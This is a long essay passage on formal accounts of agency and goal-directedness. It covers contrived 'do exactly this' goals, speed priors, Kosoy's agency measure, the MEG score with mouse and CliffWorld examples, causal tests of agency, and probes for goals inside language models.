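If a system's behaviour involves no chance, an observer can always describe the system as an agent by attributing to it the belief that it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. This applies to a falling stone as well as a chess player. An observer can also always describe the system as a device, because a sufficiently general list of devices includes every planner.

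### The goal of doing exactly this

McGregor and colleagues show how to construct the contrived goal for any deterministic policy, such as that of a triangle that always runs in circles. They build an imaginary teleo-environment, a world with a success signal, around the policy. At every step, success happens with probability 3/4 as long as all the system's earlier actions match the policy. After a single deviation, success never happens again. Every sensor reading is equally likely at every step, so the system's response to any of them can affect its later success.

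A system that follows the policy goes $n$ steps without success with probability $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that first deviates at its tenth action gets only ten chances and fails with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. Even this small loss makes the original policy the only optimal one. Any success probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If the probability were 1, the system would succeed at the first step, and its later actions would not matter.

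Conversely, no policy that involves chance is uniquely optimal for any teleo-environment. Suppose a triangle tosses a coin at a junction to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of two other triangles, one that always goes left there and one that always goes right. At least one of these does at least as well as the coin-tosser, so the coin-tosser can't be the only optimal triangle. A goal and a set of beliefs can therefore fully specify every deterministic behaviour and no others.

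A policy that involves chance can still be optimal if it ties with other policies for best. The easiest way to guarantee a tie is to choose a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that such a constant utility function makes every variable in a causal model an agent, and that it makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. The goal "do exactly this", by contrast, predicts everything, but only because somebody has already written the behaviour into it.

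McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' test. The theorem shows that, if any goal is allowed, agents have no special way of behaving that an observer could look for. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer, because they test whether goals predict behaviour better than devices do, not just whether some goal fits. A contrived goal has a low prior weight in this test because it takes so long to state.

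How much this answer depends on the list of goals becomes clear if we add some contrived goals to the grid world. Besides the four balloons, let the agent mixture include one goal for each of the $4^{24}$ response tables, namely "make the move in this table", and divide the prior equally between balloons and tables. A triangle that repeats a four-step loop for 25 steps visits four contexts, so one table in 256 prescribes all its moves. For each of these goals, every move is the best action, and the agent formula gives the run a probability of 1/26. The new mixture therefore gives it at least

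$$\frac12\times\frac1{256}\times\frac1{26}=\frac1{13{,}312},$$

which is 13.7 bits. The device mixture needs 26.1. The odds for the circling triangle were 290 million to 1 in favour of "device", and they are now about 5,000 to 1 in favour of "agent".

The triangle's behaviour is the same as before. The tables do better as goals than as devices only because the agent formula uses one error rate for the whole run, while the device formula estimates the probabilities separately in each context. If both formulas used a single error rate, they would make the same predictions from the same tables, and no run could distinguish them. The original test works because its list of goals does not include goals like these.

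### The planner inside the devices

For an observer with unlimited computing power, Orseau and colleagues suggest lists that contain every computable device and every computable goal. These lists necessarily include the contrived goals, though with low weights. They also include the planners, because of the invariance theorem. This theorem states that the shortest program for a task in one general-purpose programming language is longer than the shortest in another by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates between them.

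A planner is such an interpreter, with goals as its programs. If it takes $c$ bits to write, then

$$M_d\;\ge\;2^{-c}M_g,$$

so the agent description can never lead by more than $c$ bits. (This assumes that a program can do the planning, which is not true of AIXI.)

The goal "do exactly this" gives a limit in the other direction. Suppose the system follows a deterministic program, and that turning the program into the goal of behaving as it prescribes takes $c'$ extra bits. After $T$ steps, the agent description is then longer than the program by at most about $c'+\log_2(T+1)$ bits. The logarithmic term is there because the agent's reliability is unknown, and it is only about 20 bits even after a million steps.

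With such general lists, both descriptions come to predict a deterministic system well, and further observation then hardly changes the odds between them. In the grid world, by contrast, each lap of the loop was stronger evidence than the one before. With the general lists, the final odds may depend mostly on $c$ and $c'$, which are set by the programming language, not the system.

### Charging for computing time

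A planner that takes few bits to write may take a very long time to run, so Orseau and colleagues consider the speed prior, which penalises slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber defines this prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starting from the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that cannot be computed within time $t$ should be inversely proportional to $t$. His prior is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases, giving shorter programs more time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the previous one, so it gets half the weight.

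In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) propose a simpler version, in which a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps has a weight of $2^{-\ell}/t$. Doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program, so running for a trillion steps has the same effect as adding about 40 bits. They also prove that Schmidhuber's original prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to one with weights of $2^{-2\ell}/t$. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both are computable, but not in polynomial time.

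Orseau and colleagues penalize devices for slow computation but do not penalize agents for planning, so redescribing any slow device as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does avoids the penalty. They suggested correcting this by lowering the weight of a goal of $\ell$ bits to $2^{-2\ell}$.

Whether this works depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Suppose a program of 100 bits runs for about a trillion steps, and rewriting it as a goal takes ten more bits. The table lists the penalty for each description in bits, and the description with the smaller penalty has the higher prior weight.

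| Speed prior | As a device | As a goal, uncorrected | As a goal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues' | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Schmidhuber's | 240 | 110 | 220 |

Without the correction, the contrived goal scores better than the device under both priors. With it, the device scores better under Filan and colleagues' prior, but the goal still scores better under Schmidhuber's. Schmidhuber's prior already counts the length of a device twice, so the correction only gives goals the same length penalty as devices, and planning still carries no penalty.

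Under Filan and colleagues' prior, the correction can also go too far. Suppose a real planner pursues a 300-bit goal, and its planning routine takes 200 bits to write and a trillion steps to run. The prior assigns it 540 bits as a device and 600 as an agent, so it initially favours describing the planner as a device. A planner that did the same amount of planning for a 20-bit goal would be assigned 260 bits as a device and only 40 as an agent.

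### Separating a goal from the planner

So far the agent has pursued its goal well, apart from random mistakes. Real agents also have systematic biases, which an observer would have to infer along with the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, and that preferring simple explanations does not help.

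They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly wants to find a pair for which $p(R)=\pi$. Three such pairs always exist:

- a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
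- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of those rewards.

Reversing both the planner and the reward never changes the behaviour. For example, someone who usually wins at chess may be a good player who wants to win, or may want to lose but keep choosing moves that win.

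Occam's razor does not eliminate such explanations. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three degenerate pairs consist of the policy plus a few bits, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair that matches our ordinary judgement of the person's wishes and weaknesses is more complex, because it also has to specify where the wishes end and the weaknesses begin. The reversed version of that pair is about as complex as the original.

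Their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and they admit that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible pair could be written as a single character. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or planning, which no amount of observation can supply.

Orseau and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fixing the planner, but some of it remains in their formula. For example, a heater with two outputs, on and off, might respond correctly ten times. If its goal is to keep the room near the set temperature, all ten responses are best actions, and the run has a probability of 1/11. The probability is also 1/11 if its goal is to keep the room away from that temperature, because all ten responses are then mistakes and only one mistake is possible at each step. The two probabilities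 are equal because the formula gives equal weight to every error rate from 0 to 1, including those of agents that nearly always act against their goals. (In the grid world a mistake can be any of three moves, so the probabilities differ.) Limiting the error rate to less than one half would solve the problem. That limit is a normative assumption, though surely a mild one.

### Kosoy's measure of agency

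Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, thinks simplicity can do more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow. She has offered an algorithmic definition of agency as a possible formalization of the intentional stance that avoids contrived goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) contains her current version. For a policy $\pi$, it amounts to

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,M}\Bigl(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Bigr).$$

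Here $U$ is a utility function, $M$ is a programming language whose Solomonoff prior is the agent's initial beliefs, and $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ according to $U$, given those beliefs. To find the score, one looks for a goal and beliefs that are simple to state but under which it is hard to do as well as $\pi$.

Both trivial goals fail this test. If the goal is "do exactly what $\pi$ does", no other policy does as well as $\pi$, so the first term is $K(\pi)$. But the goal contains a full description of $\pi$, so the second term is about the same and the difference is near zero. If the goal is constant, every policy does equally well, including some that take only a few bits to write, so the first term is tiny. AIXI has an infinite score because no computable policy can match it. A computable policy scores at most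 about $K(\pi)$, and Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The interpreter is a problem here too. If a short program can work out the best actions for $U$, then that program is a policy at least as good as $\pi$, and it is only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs. A program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation is short, so even a perfect chess player would score close to zero if it knew the rules from the start. A formal intentional stance should not give this result, since chess computers were Dennett's first example.

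Kosoy expects a realistic version to count computing time too. She has proposed a measure of complexity that sums program length, the logarithm of computing time and a penalty for memory use. At one bit per doubling of computing time, a search through about $10^{120}$ chess games would add about 400 bits. A fast player that matched the search would then get credit for achieving what otherwise takes an enormous calculation, which is much closer to Dennett's reason for using the intentional stance.

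Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether the observer can also recover the goal. She agrees that there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock, but she expects the goal to become nearly unique as the agency score grows. Her scheme again relies on an assumption about the planner, namely that the system is trying to maximize $U$. This rules out the reversed explanation, because a strong chess player does very badly if $U$ rewards losing. Nobody has proved that the goal becomes unique. Kosoy's first precise conjecture, for the special case of AIXI, was false as stated, and other versions remain open.

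### Planets that minimize something

Physicists have long been able to write mechanics as optimization, even for planets, which were supposed to be the clear case in which goals are useless. The action of a body's journey is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the whole journey. A body travelling between two given places in a given time takes a path for which the action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path make almost no difference to the action.

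Consider a ball that someone throws straight up and catches at the same height two seconds later. Let its height in metres be $a\,t(2-t)$, where a larger $a$ means a higher throw, and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared. For each kilogram of the ball, the action is

$$\int_0^2\left(\tfrac12a^2(2-2t)^2-10\,a\,t(2-t)\right)dt=\frac{4a^2-40a}{3}.$$

The action is lowest at $a=5$, which gives a peak of 5 metres, the same peak that Newton's laws give. Orseau and colleagues rejected "it wants to reach the ground" because this goal does not explain the stone's parabola. The goal "it wants to keep the action low" does explain the parabola and, with the right formula for gravity, also explains planetary orbits.

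The action principle takes about as many words to state as Newton's law, so length is no reason to prefer either. They differ in what someone needs to know to make a prediction. To use the principle directly, she has to know where the planet will be at the end of the journey, which is usually what she wants to find out. Newton's law needs only the planet's present position and velocity, which she can observe. She can derive an equation from the principle that works forwards from these, but that equation is Newton's law.

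A planet also lacks the flexibility that makes goals useful for predicting animals. If a passing star disturbs its orbit, the planet follows a path of stationary action to somewhere other than where it would have been. We therefore can't predict that it will reach a given place "somehow", as Bennett predicts that an animal will get to the rabbit. It is also inaccurate to say that the planet minimizes action, because over a long enough stretch of an orbit the action is stationary but not the lowest possible.

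The device description therefore remains more practical for planets, but only for an observer who cares how much work prediction takes. The lengths of the two descriptions alone give no good reason to prefer it.

### A lookup table that converses

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the opposite case, a machine that behaves exactly like a thinker but does no thinking. He thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. Its programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that can take place in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

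A test based only on behaviour must give the machine and a real conversationalist the same result, because their responses are identical. This is not a problem for Orseau and colleagues, who already accept that it is natural to take the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, although the network only reacts to positions. A program that thinks and produces the same replies would also describe the machine's behaviour, and would be far shorter than the table.

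Inspecting the machine's internal states does not automatically reveal the table either. The machine has a separate state for each possible conversation so far, and an observer can assign to each state the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give someone who had read that conversation. This interpretation passes Virgo and colleagues' consistency test whatever prior the observer starts with.

To exclude Block's table, she has to ask how hard the interpretation is to carry out. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a criterion of this kind, on which a physical system has a real pattern to the extent that a short program can translate its states into the pattern. A program that translated positions in the table into beliefs would have to do the thinking that the machine doesn't do. If a real thinker already stores its beliefs in some orderly way, the translation could be much shorter.

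Nobody could build the table that Block's machine needs, because it would have too many entries. If the person at the keyboard types 1,000 characters using 30 keys, there are about $10^{1477}$ possible inputs, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Anything real that converses well for an hour must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way. Block's machine is a good objection to Dennett's claim that predictability is all there is to being a believer, but a much weaker objection to using the intentional stance on things that exist, because their good conversation is strong evidence that they do more than look up replies in a list.

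### Choosing what to compare

In each of these cases, the observer can distinguish agents from devices only by limiting the comparison, most effectively by restricting which goals are allowed. The grid-world test gives sensible answers when the only allowed goals are the four balloons, but absurd ones when every response table counts as a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) deals with constant goals by scoring how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour.

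Restricting the policies available to the system does not help in the same way. A policy that is uniquely optimal among all policies is also uniquely optimal in any subset that contains it, so every deterministic system keeps its contrived goal. The restriction can even make more behaviours uniquely optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues show that a random policy, tossing a coin at every exit, is uniquely optimal among those available to the absent-minded driver, who has no memory.

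The choice of programming language, or reference machine, matters most when the lists are general. If planning is a built-in command that takes five bits, the agent description can never lead by more than 32 to 1. In a language where the planner takes 200 bits, the lead can be enormous. When the descriptions differ enough in length, the choice of language hardly matters, which Millhouse considers good enough for practical purposes. But the highest odds in the grid-world experiments, 700 trillion to 1, amount to only 49 bits, which a change of language could easily outweigh if the lists were universal.

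The observer's limits also matter. Orseau and colleagues mention, but do not develop, a prior that depends on her computing power and background knowledge. Such a prior would fit Dennett's examples best, since the intentional stance mostly saves calculation.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame. A frame specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables decide whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees under one frame and no goal under another. Abel and colleagues argue that each of the four choices is arbitrary and that agency therefore exists only relative to a frame. They make this argument philosophically and leave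 a mathematical definition and a proof for later.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that goal-directedness is not an objective property and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But the fact that a property is relative does not by itself show that it isn't objective. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet once the frame is fixed, people can measure speed and be wrong about it. Likewise, given the four balloons, the response tables and the formulas, it is a mathematical fact that the odds in the grid world favour describing the circling triangle as a device.

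Dennett can accept most of this. He never thought that the mere possibility of an intentional description made something a believer, and the contrived goal in his lectern example is the kind that the specification theorem supplies. It is harder for him to maintain that the success of the intentional stance is perfectly objective. Abel and colleagues suggest formalizing the stance as a rule for choosing frames, under which we treat a system as an agent when doing so best predicts or explains its behaviour. But measuring how well a description predicts already requires a list of goals, a language and a limit on computing time.

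Observers are not really free to make some of these choices, however. A person watching a chess computer cannot choose to calculate a trillion times faster, or to find a circuit diagram easier to use than the rules of chess, so "it wants to win" is the better description for her. An observer with unlimited computing power would not have these limits, and the choice between descriptions becomes arbitrary mainly for that observer.

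## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

An observer can use the posterior for "agent" to choose between two labels, but not to measure how goal-directed a system is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues replace the two labels with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does.

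### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how well the goal "get the cheese" predicts the mouse's behavior, an observer needs a model of an imperfect cheese-seeker, since a perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way.

For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues model the agent with the highest-entropy policy, which is the most random policy that succeeds that often. They therefore assume nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. At 50% success, the policy is to choose a side by tossing a coin. At 80%, it is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on.

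The observer then picks the model that best predicts the mouse, which here is the one with 80% success. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx -0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. If a mouse always gets the cheese, a model can predict its choice with certainty, so that mouse's MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

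In general, for a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $u$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\log\pi'(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac1A\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $s_t$ is what the system can observe at step $t$, $A$ is the number of possible actions, and $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies for $u$, one for each level of success. If the observer doesn't know the goal, she calculates the score for every utility function in some class and takes the highest.

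She can estimate the score from a record of behaviour, but a short record makes it too high. After a single trial, some model in the range predicts the mouse's choice with certainty, whichever way it went, so even a mouse that tosses a coin gets 0.69. (MacDermott and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which can't be right for small samples.)

### Soft-optimal policies

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the most random policy at each level of success is a "soft-optimal" one. Like the models of Baker and colleagues and of Ramachandran and Amir, it gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses well. But it calculates the value $Q$ differently:

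$$Q(s,y)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[u+\frac1\beta\log\sum_{y'}e^{\beta Q(s',y')}\Bigr].$$

An ordinary planner values the next position, $s'$, by its best continuation. The logarithm of the sum also depends on how many good continuations there are. Suppose one door leads to a single route to the cheese, another leads to two, and all three routes are equally long. In a deterministic maze, a soft-optimal mouse takes each route equally often, so it uses the second door twice as often as the first.

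The algorithm finds the best $\beta$ by comparing the average utility of the soft-optimal policy with that of the real system. It raises $\beta$ if the policy does worse, lowers it if the policy does better, and stops when their average utilities are equal.

By these formulas, the score for a known goal depends only on the system's average performance. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, succeeds in 80% of trials overall. Its MEG is also 0.19, although an observer who knew about its weak side could predict its behavior much better.

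Fitting $\beta$ also makes the score independent of the scale of the utility function. Suppose the observer fixed $\beta$ at 1 and gave the cheese a utility of 1 and its absence −1. The average log probability for the mouse that always succeeds would be −0.13. With utilities of 2 and −2 it would be −0.018, so the mouse would seem keener on the cheese only because the utilities were larger. For the mouse with 80% success, the same change would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. When the observer fits $\beta$, doubling the utilities halves $\beta$ and the predictions stay the same.

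The score is zero if the system cannot affect the goal, because all policies then do equally well and the most random of them is random guessing.

The score doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the model with a negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident. They mention that making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance would separate the two cases.

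### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it up an extra square. It earns 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

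The first experiment used epsilon-greedy policies with $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9. With the true reward as the goal, the score fell from 2.4 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.8. When a neural network instead searched for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score, the scores at the same values of $\varepsilon$ were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. The large gap between the two scores at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is probably due to the cliff. A few random steps beside it lose a lot of reward, and the known-goal score depends only on the average reward, even if the agent's movements are still easy to predict.

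The second experiment used optimal policies but made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | True reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easier, more policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The scores for the true reward mostly fall as the goal gets easier, although the last one rises. The true reward is itself a function of the squares, so the search should never score below it. The 34.3 in the first row therefore means that the search missed the best function. MacDermott and colleagues say that the search guarantees only a lower bound.

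The search scores stay high because the optimal policy always moves toward the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks like the policy of an agent whose only goal is to reach those squares, which is a narrower goal and harder to achieve by accident.

### Better than chance, but better than physics?

Orseau and colleagues compare a description that uses a goal with one that doesn't, whereas MEG compares it with guessing. Suppose the triangle has ten steps to reach a balloon ten cells away along a corridor. Only one sequence of moves succeeds, so a triangle that follows it gets the maximum score, 13.9 nats or 20 bits. But the device mixture, which contains no information about balloons, needs only 8.2 bits to describe ten steps to the right, so it saves 11.8 of the 20 bits that MEG attributes to the goal.

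The triangle that circles far from any balloon scores close to zero for each balloon, as a triangle moving at random would. If the observer may use any function of the triangle's position, she can suppose that it wants to be in the four cells of its loop. This goal predicts that the triangle will stay in the loop but not which way round it will go, so it saves one of the two bits available at each step. The rule "always turn right" predicts every move, but MEG does not test descriptions of this kind.

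Scoring a goal by how much better it predicts than guessing loses a contrast that Dennett drew with his example of a lectern. If the observer lists "stay" and "move" as the lectern's options, the desire to stay put predicts its behavior perfectly and gets the highest possible score. Dennett rejected that desire because everyone could already predict the lectern without it. An observer could restore his contrast by subtracting the score of the best mechanical description instead of the score of guessing, which would bring the measure back to something like Orseau and colleagues' odds.

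MEG can also give high scores for contrived goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal may refer to its own actions. They therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as states of the environment. This helps only to the extent that those variables don't reveal the actions, and the lectern's position reveals exactly whether it has moved.

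### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

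Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock as an agent. The grid-world formulas do this if an observer models the rock as having four possible outputs, including "stay", and considers four goals that each require a different output. The calculation for ten steps of staying put is then the same as for ten steps along the corridor, and it gives "agent" a posterior probability of 87%.

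The paper's example is a mouse on ice. The mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

An experimenter now changes one rule of this world at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse switches to choosing left. If the ice reverses the mouse's choice three times out of four, the mouse also switches to choosing left. The way the mouse chooses therefore depends on the consequences of its choices.

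To test whether the mouse cares about its position only as a means to get cheese, the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under some strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes and never change their policy without a reason.

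A thermostat on its own fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that switching it on cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning similarly, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy.

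The causal test is stricter than Dennett's view. A chess program that does not learn would keep trying to give checkmate even if a new rule made checkmate lose the game, so on its own it fails the test. Its opponent still does best to treat it as a player that wants to win. Dennett's improved thermostat might pass if it could detect that the heater was cooling the room and try something else.

The test's result also depends on which changes count as changes to how the world works. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanisms", the rules that relate variables to their causes. MacDermott and colleagues object that there is no criterion for telling the two apart. In their own example, the mouse can tell where the cheese is. The test detects an agent if the cheese's location is classed as a mechanism, but not if it is classed as an ordinary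 variable, although the causal relations are the same.

The same applies to the thermostat. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room too hot, so its effect on comfort depends on the room's temperature, which the thermostat responds to. An experimenter who treated the temperature as a mechanism would find that the thermostat is an agent, without help from the designer.

Leaving a variable out of the model can also change the result. If the model of the mouse on ice omits the cheese, the test identifies the mouse's position as its goal.

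### Looking for goals inside a network

Goal-directedness might be better measured by looking inside a system than by observing its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera present a classifier for small artificial worlds and also look inside Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They reason that a system that gets reward in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one that gets it everywhere, so traces of sparse reward inside a model would indicate goal-directedness.

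The researchers trained versions of the model further on mathematics problems. In the "dense" version, every token (a word or part of a word) counted towards the training error, while in the "sparse" versions only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text did. They then trained a classifier to tell dense from sparse versions using the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. The classifier also correctly ranked versions trained on a different set of problems, from the one-token version as the sparsest to the dense version.

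The classifier clearly generalized to new data, but it is doubtful that it was detecting goal-directedness. Predicting one random token requires no more foresight than predicting all of them. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have detected side effects of the training method. In their ten-state worlds, where they could calculate the optimal policies, their classifiers could not adequately distinguish sparse from dense rewards.

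They got another negative result with policies for a simulated taxi. They changed 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and a classifier rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They suspect the classifier was measuring how often a policy stays in the same state.

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that such searches can work. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many settings of the weights can do the same job.

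This is weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups does not pursue anything, and because its task is hard to recognise from raw weights. The networks were linear, so if they had several layers, multiplying the layers together would give each network's boundary between the groups. The task should be much easier to recognise from that boundary.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument is better. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on what the yellow things around it are, which nobody could discover by examining the mouse alone.

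### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise behavioural measures, particularly MEG. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese, and they worry that any agent would count as pursuing anything it cannot influence. But MEG is zero in this case, which means that the goal does not help predict the mouse's behaviour. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score there. That is true, but the score measures an advantage over guessing, and no policy has one in this grid.

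Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same worry about a stone that craves cheese and a mouse next to a black hole. If the stone has only one possible action, its highest possible score is $\log 1=0$. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, and they think its score depends on whether the model includes an effect of its choice on the outcome. MEG is zero by definition either way. Even if the diagram has an arrow from the choice to the outcome, all policies do equally well, so the only model of the mouse's behaviour is random guessing.

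If a mouse searches carefully for cheese that somebody has removed, Dennett would say that it wants cheese and believes there is some. But if the observer calculates MEG in the real maze, the result is zero, because nothing the mouse does there can get it any cheese. To credit the mouse for its search, the observer would have to calculate MEG in the maze as the mouse believes it to be, and MEG offers no way to find out what the mouse believes.

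Goals can also be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now, just to have it, or only to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could distinguish such goals. MEG gives two goals the same score if they predict the same behaviour in the situations the observer considers. When the predictions differ, the scores can differ too, but the correct goal doesn't always score higher. In CliffWorld with a four-square goal, MEG gave a higher score to the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares, although the policy was optimal for the wider one.

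An experiment could separate those two goals. If the nearest squares stopped giving reward and the agent knew this, it would go to the others if its goal was to reach any of the four. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of intervention, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it might distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit past behaviour. No finite set of experiments could rule out every alternative goal, but for Dennett the difference between two goals would not matter if they never led to different predictions.

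Rajcic and Søgaard's best objection to MEG involves two mice that move at the same time, each able to smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision depends on the other, so a causal diagram of the example contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. The example is slightly confused, since neither mouse can observe a decision that the other makes at the same moment. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, the diagram has no loop.

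Competition between the mice creates a deeper problem. When one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To calculate MEG for one mouse, the observer has to know how other policies would do in the same environment, which now includes a rival. If she assumes that the rival's policy stays the same, the calculation works as before. But if the rival would adapt, she first has to work out how each mouse would respond to the other, and the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

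Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents from the start, so competing mice are less of a problem for their method. Cooperating mice are harder to handle because the method assigns all the decisions to one agent when two agents share a goal. It would therefore count two mice that both benefit from finding the cheese as a single agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MEG does depend on the observer's choices. If she counts staying still as one of the mouse's options, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores $\ln 3\approx1.10$ instead of 0.69, although its behaviour is the same. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides. Once the observer has fixed these choices, though, the score is a matter of fact,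 as with speed.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without deciding in advance what the agents want. It is hard to see how this avoids the problem, because an observer who calls a mouse persistent has to say what it keeps trying to do.

### Skill and effort in language models

Because MEG for a known goal depends only on average success, it cannot distinguish a system that does not try from one that tries and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this objection to several measures, including MEG. They define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a system actually uses:

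$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow}-\text{random result}}.$$

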